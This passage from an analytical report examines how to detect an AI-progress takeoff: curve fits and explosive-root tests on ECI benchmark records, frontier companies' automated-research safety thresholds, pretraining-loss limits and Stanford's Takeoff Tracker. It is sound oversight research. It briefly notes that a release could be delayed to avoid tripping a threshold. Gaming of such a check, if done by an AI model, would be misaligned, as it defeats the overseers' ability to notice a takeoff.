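| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | two lines | No | No |
| Line with at most one break | one or two slopes | No | No |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Yes | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Yes | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p above 1 | Yes | No |
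| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Yes | Faster than any fixed root |

An explosive-root test is designed to find exponential paths. Each step along the exponential curve adds a fixed percentage of the curve's current distance from a. In the Dickey-Fuller regression, that percentage is β and the constant is −βa.

Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the earliest data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. The first fit used as few as four or five points, and the main criterion was the forecast error over the next six months. A power law has four parameters, so it can pass exactly through four points and still forecast badly. The procedure therefore penalizes flexible curves without an explicit penalty like the BIC's.

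Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. But Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

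These results suggest that a rejection on the full ECI record would probably be a false alarm, because a pair of straight lines predicted better than the curve with an explosive root. But several upward-bending curves also did well, so the evidence against continuing acceleration is not strong.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because it labels models as reasoning or non-reasoning, which nobody could have done in June 2024, when the ECI forecasts begin. A live alarm would lack this advantage, since an analyst watching for the next change will not know in advance which models belong to the new group.

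Epoch's comparison has no false-alarm rate. To check how secure the ranking was, the researchers dropped single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and looked at whether another curve then ranked first. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal test. The forecasts also overlap, so one surprising model can count against a curve several times. The candidates include no S-curve, so the comparison could not have found one, although the curves made of two straight lines could have shown a slowdown.

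### Four ways to prepare the data

Epoch repeated the comparison with four versions of each series, and its main conclusions were the same for all of them:

- Records only: the frontier series, with one observation per record.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- Daily maximum: the best score so far on each day, carried forward until the next record.
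- Daily interpolation: a straight line from each record to the next.

Using named releases avoids selecting models because their scores are too high by chance, and it allows the series to fall. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 in March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April. But the companies decide which releases count as main ones, and they can change how they name models.

The daily versions turn 18 records into 1,184 observations without adding information. This does little harm when comparing forecasts, but it can invalidate a significance test. The next table illustrates this with a hand calculation of the Dickey-Fuller regression with a constant and no lags. Every row uses the same 18 ECI records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

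| Version of the series | Observations | β per step | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 18 | −0.017 | −0.46 |
| Monthly, carried forward | 40 | 0.024 | 1.15 |
| Daily, carried forward | 1,184 | 0.0008 | 1.05 |
| Daily, interpolated | 1,184 | 0.0010 | 13.9 |

The test shows no sign of explosive growth when the series has one observation per record, because records came more often but did not get larger. The monthly series does reflect the change, and its t-ratio is well above the standard cutoff of −0.08. A rough allowance for drift raises the cutoff to about 1.2, and the t-ratio is just below that, so it does not raise an alarm.

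Carrying records forward every day instead of every month makes almost no difference to the t-ratio, because the added days contain no gains and so lower the estimated noise per step and the estimated β together. But the recommended minimum window for 1,184 daily observations is only 74 days, while GPT-4's record stood for 352 days and o1's for 104. In some windows the level therefore never changes and the regression cannot be run, while in others a single jump determines the result.

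Interpolation is much worse. Between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the index rose by 1.96 points in 104 days. Interpolation turns this into 104 identical daily gains of 0.019 points, and the regression counts each one as separate evidence that progress was steady at that level. The series has only 17 gaps between records. Dividing 13.9 by the square root of 1,183/17 reduces it to about 1.7, which better reflects the evidence in the data.

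Adding lags would remove much of this correlation, but the gaps between records vary too much for a small number of lags to fit them all. Monthly observations carried forward suit an explosive-root test better. The analyst should then simulate critical values from series that also stay flat in most months and jump in the others.

### From 169 to 174

By October 2026, the frontier was still close to the trend of 14 points a year that began in September 2024. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, about two points above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

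A gain of five points from one record is large, but two of the 17 earlier gains were larger (o1-mini's 6.6 points and o1's 6.0). Both came at the start of the 2024 acceleration, so a gain of this size is consistent with another change in pace.

Measurement error alone probably can't explain the new record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. A five-point lead should be at least as certain. Switching to the Bayesian method changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Fable 5.2 is therefore very likely more capable than its predecessors, but its score, which Bogaart and colleagues call "just one data point," is weak evidence of how fast the next models will improve.

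Running the monthly regression through November shows how much the result depends on where the series starts. The later scores are approximate because they come from the new version of the index. The calculation also assumes that GPT-6 Astra set its record in September.

| First month | t-ratio through June 2026 | t-ratio through November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| September 2024 | −0.35 | 0.6 |

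With a cutoff of about 1.2, the full record now raises an alarm, but the record since September 2024 does not. The alarm therefore depends on comparison with the slow progress of 2023 and early 2024, and an analyst who accepts that the pace changed in 2024 should not take it as evidence of a takeoff. Dating GPT-6 Astra to October would raise the November figures by only about 0.1.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to faster progress, but here too it is hard to tell a jump from a change of slope. METR's assessment used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

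Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a jump also fits well if the slope afterward is 1.63 times the earlier one. Either way, the pace seems to have risen, though perhaps only once.

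Later records will help distinguish these possibilities. The next table shows where the ECI frontier would be on four paths starting from 174. On the last path, the monthly gain starts at the usual 1.17 points and grows by 10% each month.

| What happens after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores return to the old trend line | 175 | 182 |
| The lead stays, and the old pace continues | 181 | 188 |
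| The pace has doubled once | 188 | 202 |
| Monthly gains grow by 10% a month | 184 | 201 |

Six months of new scores should give a fair idea of whether Fable 5.2 was an isolated jump, since a doubled pace would by then put the frontier 13 points above the old trend. A takeoff would take longer to distinguish from a one-time doubling of the pace. After a year, the scores in the two cases would differ by only one point, although the frontier would be gaining 3.7 points a month in a takeoff and 2.3 at the doubled pace.

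## Company thresholds and an economic tracker that watch for faster progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety threshold for automated AI research that depends on the pace of AI progress. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has a tracker that looks for a similar acceleration in economic data. The thresholds and the tracker face the same problems with baselines, short records and false alarms as explosive-root tests do.

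### The companies' thresholds

The most detailed threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on July 8. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, under these conditions:

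- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
- The baseline takes in both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

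The last condition comes close to the definition of takeoff onset. Without it, a one-time doubling of the pace would be enough.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces the policy's example of a doubled pace. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace squares that gain to 81-fold rather than doubling it to 18-fold, so Anthropic measures pace on a logarithmic scale.

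OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets a faster pace over a shorter period. Its threshold is met when improvements like the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth as long as equivalent progress did in 2024, "sustainably for several months." Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

### A common rule of five times the trend

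*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes combining these into one rule, under which a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. No company has this exact rule. The factor of five comes from OpenAI, and three months is the paper's interpretation of "several".

With that choice, the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds imply the same lead over the old trend. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the pace produces 24 months' worth. Each total is 12 months more than the normal pace would produce in the same time.

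The rule has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the ECI. The paper prefers it to METR's time horizon, which was running out of difficult tasks by May 2026.
2. Fit a trend to one company's scores over a fixed period. Its slope, r₀, is the baseline.
3. Divide the latest record's gain over an earlier record from the same company by the time between them. The threshold is crossed if this rate is at least 5r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart.

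If a company releases models more often than every three months, the third step goes back to the most recent record that is old enough.

The paper applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, with a score of 161 on the company's own version of the index. Because Opus 4.6 was only two months old, the paper compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. The baseline is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66, well short of 5.

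That baseline comes from just two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio would be 2.4 if the gap between their scores were two points larger, and 3.0 if it were two points smaller.

Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, contains other comparisons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes that Anthropic found when it let the trend change at either of two earlier models. The same jump in capability produces four very different ratios:

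| Comparison | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, trend changes at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Common rule, Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Common rule without the three-month minimum, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| System card, trend changes at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

None of the ratios reaches 5, but some are above 2 and others are below it. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the same month and did little to settle whether the ratio is above 2. According to its system card, as quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it is only about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview.

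A company could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 20.5 points in three months would just meet the common rule, but if the company released the model three months later with no further improvement, the measured pace would be only 2.5 times the baseline. The paper suggests that outside auditors may need to see capability levels before release.

### Fixed and moving baselines

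The common rule fixes its baseline period because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a continuous acceleration. The table below compares each month's gain with two baselines, the pace before anything changed and the average over the previous 12 months. It covers two paths, a takeoff in which monthly gains grow by 10% a month and a one-time doubling.

| Months since the change | Takeoff, fixed baseline | Takeoff, moving baseline | One-time doubling, fixed baseline | One-time doubling, moving baseline |
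|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With the moving baseline, the ratio never reaches 2 during the takeoff, even when progress is almost ten times as fast as before. This is because the average used as the baseline also rises quickly as progress speeds up each month.

The moving baseline, though, better distinguishes a one-time doubling from a takeoff, because its ratio returns to 1 within about a year after the doubling but stays at 1.8 in a takeoff. An analyst could report both ratios, using the fixed baseline to show how much faster progress has become and the moving one to show whether it is still speeding up. Both could use averages over several months, since a single month's gain is mostly noise.

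Fixed baselines also become outdated. The ECI frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, so even steady progress since then would look like a permanent doubling against a 2023 baseline. In the paper, the baseline period can be either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and the second would give a somewhat higher baseline if progress had already accelerated.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded this to remove the fixed period, and called the change a clarification. A baseline that excludes help from AI should not rise during an AI-driven takeoff, so it avoids the problem in the table. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models, so the company has to estimate it.

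### How often the rules would be wrong

Anthropic's threshold sets no false-alarm rate, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives none for the common rule. An analyst can work out rough rates for the illustrative index that gains 1.2 points a month with shocks of 1.5 points. In this example, the analyst estimates the baseline from 24 steady months and checks once, 12 months later. The last two rows use critical values that give a 5% false-alarm rate.

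| Rule | Steady pace | Pace doubled for 12 months | Gains growing by 10% a month for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's progress at least twice the baseline | about 5% | about 50% | about 47% |
| Last three months at least five times the baseline | under 1% | about 2% | about 7% |
| Average pace higher than before | 5% | about 72% | about 69% |
| Explosive-root regression on all 36 months | 5% | about 59% | about 72% |

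The doubling rule has a reasonable false-alarm rate here, but only by luck, because that rate depends on the noise and the length of the baseline. The rule misses about half of all real doublings, for the same reason as the ECI detector with its threshold of 2. A test for any increase in pace detects far more real doublings with the same number of false alarms.

Unlike the doubling rule and the comparison of averages, the explosive-root regression is more likely to raise an alarm for the takeoff than for the one-time doubling. The difference is too small to tell the two apart, though. The five-times rule is also more likely to raise an alarm for the takeoff, but it would miss more than nine takeoffs in ten. The regression would give Anthropic's threshold a known error rate. It could not help with the condition about cause, because more computing power and better AI researchers can bend a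 benchmark series in the same way.

The five-times rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it is very slow. Even without noise, this takeoff would not meet it until month 18, when the index would already have made 50 months' worth of normal progress. It would meet the doubling rule in month 13. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its rule is conservative and presents it as a minimum that every company should be willing to adopt. That is a fair reason to use the rule as a common minimum, but not as an early warning.

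### Anthropic's decision that it has met the threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a share-offering filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

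Estimates of the pace had been rising for weeks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system cards put the speedup at 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a later Haiku model, and METR then got 1.9 after adding unreleased models. METR's 95% interval extends well below and above 2, so the data cannot show whether the pace has doubled.

Whether progress has doubled also depends on whether the baseline is the past pace or what the pace would be now without AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of that, or 0.18. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.18 times the old one. The current pace would therefore be nearly double the old one but only about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) the pace without AI.

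This calculation is crude, because METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and AI may already have helped during the earlier period. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Anthropic's models may also have crossed the threshold months before the filing. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

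In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

Relying on expectations makes sense given this delay, since a benchmark score reflects research that is already finished. An explosive-root test would handle the delay worse because it uses only past scores. But outsiders can rerun a test on published scores, whereas they cannot check Anthropic's decision. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

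Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first measure could rise before benchmark scores do, so it might reveal an acceleration sooner. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

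### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pacing AI development with a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

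OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the loss. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If the common rule used loss instead of the ECI, OpenAI would have comfortably crossed its threshold.

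However, loss and capability can accelerate at different times. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. An alarm based on loss would have missed much of the progress that reasoning models brought after 2024.

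Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback Lorica describes is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The other is that they could use a pause to find better training methods.

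Loss has one big advantage over the ECI for an explosive-root test, because a fixed set of text gives a scale that doesn't shift when new benchmarks arrive. Companies could also measure loss on unreleased models, which would lengthen the series. The analyst would reverse the sign so that progress counts as a rise. But 13 models are too few, and a single change of slope like the one in February would tend to set off the test. Some of any text is also unpredictable, so loss has a floor and its fall cannot accelerate forever.

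### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Takeoff Tracker looks for acceleration in the US economy. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether AI would push growth past a point where it kept rising at an ever-increasing pace. Nordhaus concluded that such a point was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his six tests:

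| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | No, because timely estimates are difficult |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital rises relative to output | No, because a takeoff could move it either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | No, because regular estimates are hard to find |

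The lab added measures such as output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators. It grades each one as follows:

1. Fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, with errors that can carry over from one period to the next.
2. Simulate many artificial histories from that fit, and fit the same model to each one, to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.
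3. Simulate the years after 2019 around the trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had gone flat in that year.
4. Compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value from the 80th to the 95th percentile is mild evidence of takeoff, and anything higher is strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence.

These were the readings in June 2026:

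| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and primary energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
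| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. The tracker's percentiles imply a 5% false-alarm rate per indicator for a strong grade, so it is the only rule here with a built-in error rate. With 12 indicators, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong grades. If the indicators were independent, the chance of two or more strong grades would be 12%, so two are not very surprising.

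Several indicators measure closely related things, such as software's share of two overlapping totals, so they are not independent. The average number of false signals is still 0.6, but several are more likely to appear together. Monthly updates add further chances of a false alarm.

More seriously, the 5% rate applies only if an indicator stayed flat after 2010. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.02 a year since then, with noise of about 0.1. By 2026 it would be 0.32 above its 2010 level, but the cutoff for strong evidence would be only about 0.16 above that level, so the indicator would get a strong grade about 94% of the time without any acceleration. The lab describes both indicators that received strong grades as continuing their historical upward trends.

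The lab chose this deliberately because it counts a trend's persistence as evidence. That makes sense for capital's share of income, which would have to keep rising toward 100% if machines replaced human labor. But a steady rise that began long before modern AI is weak evidence about whether a takeoff has started.

The simulations may also be too narrow for indicators whose shocks never fade, possibly including interest rates. Short samples make these shocks look temporary, so the simulated values stay too close to the 2010 level. A rough calculation for quarterly data suggests that an indicator with a unit root and no trend would get a strong grade about 30% of the time.

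An explosive-root test with the right critical values would help with both problems, because its null hypothesis allows for steady growth and permanent shocks. Applied to capital's share of income, it would check whether the rise is speeding up, not just whether it has continued. For output, the test would need to use the logarithm, since output growing at a steady 2% a year has a root of 1.02 when measured in dollars.

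But the test would react more slowly to recent changes. A quarterly series from 1997 to mid-2026 has 118 observations, so the recommended minimum window is 21 quarters. If AI had begun to accelerate the economy in early 2025, every window would contain at least three years of earlier data. The tracker can respond to a single unusual year, but it too can respond only after AI progress affects the economy.
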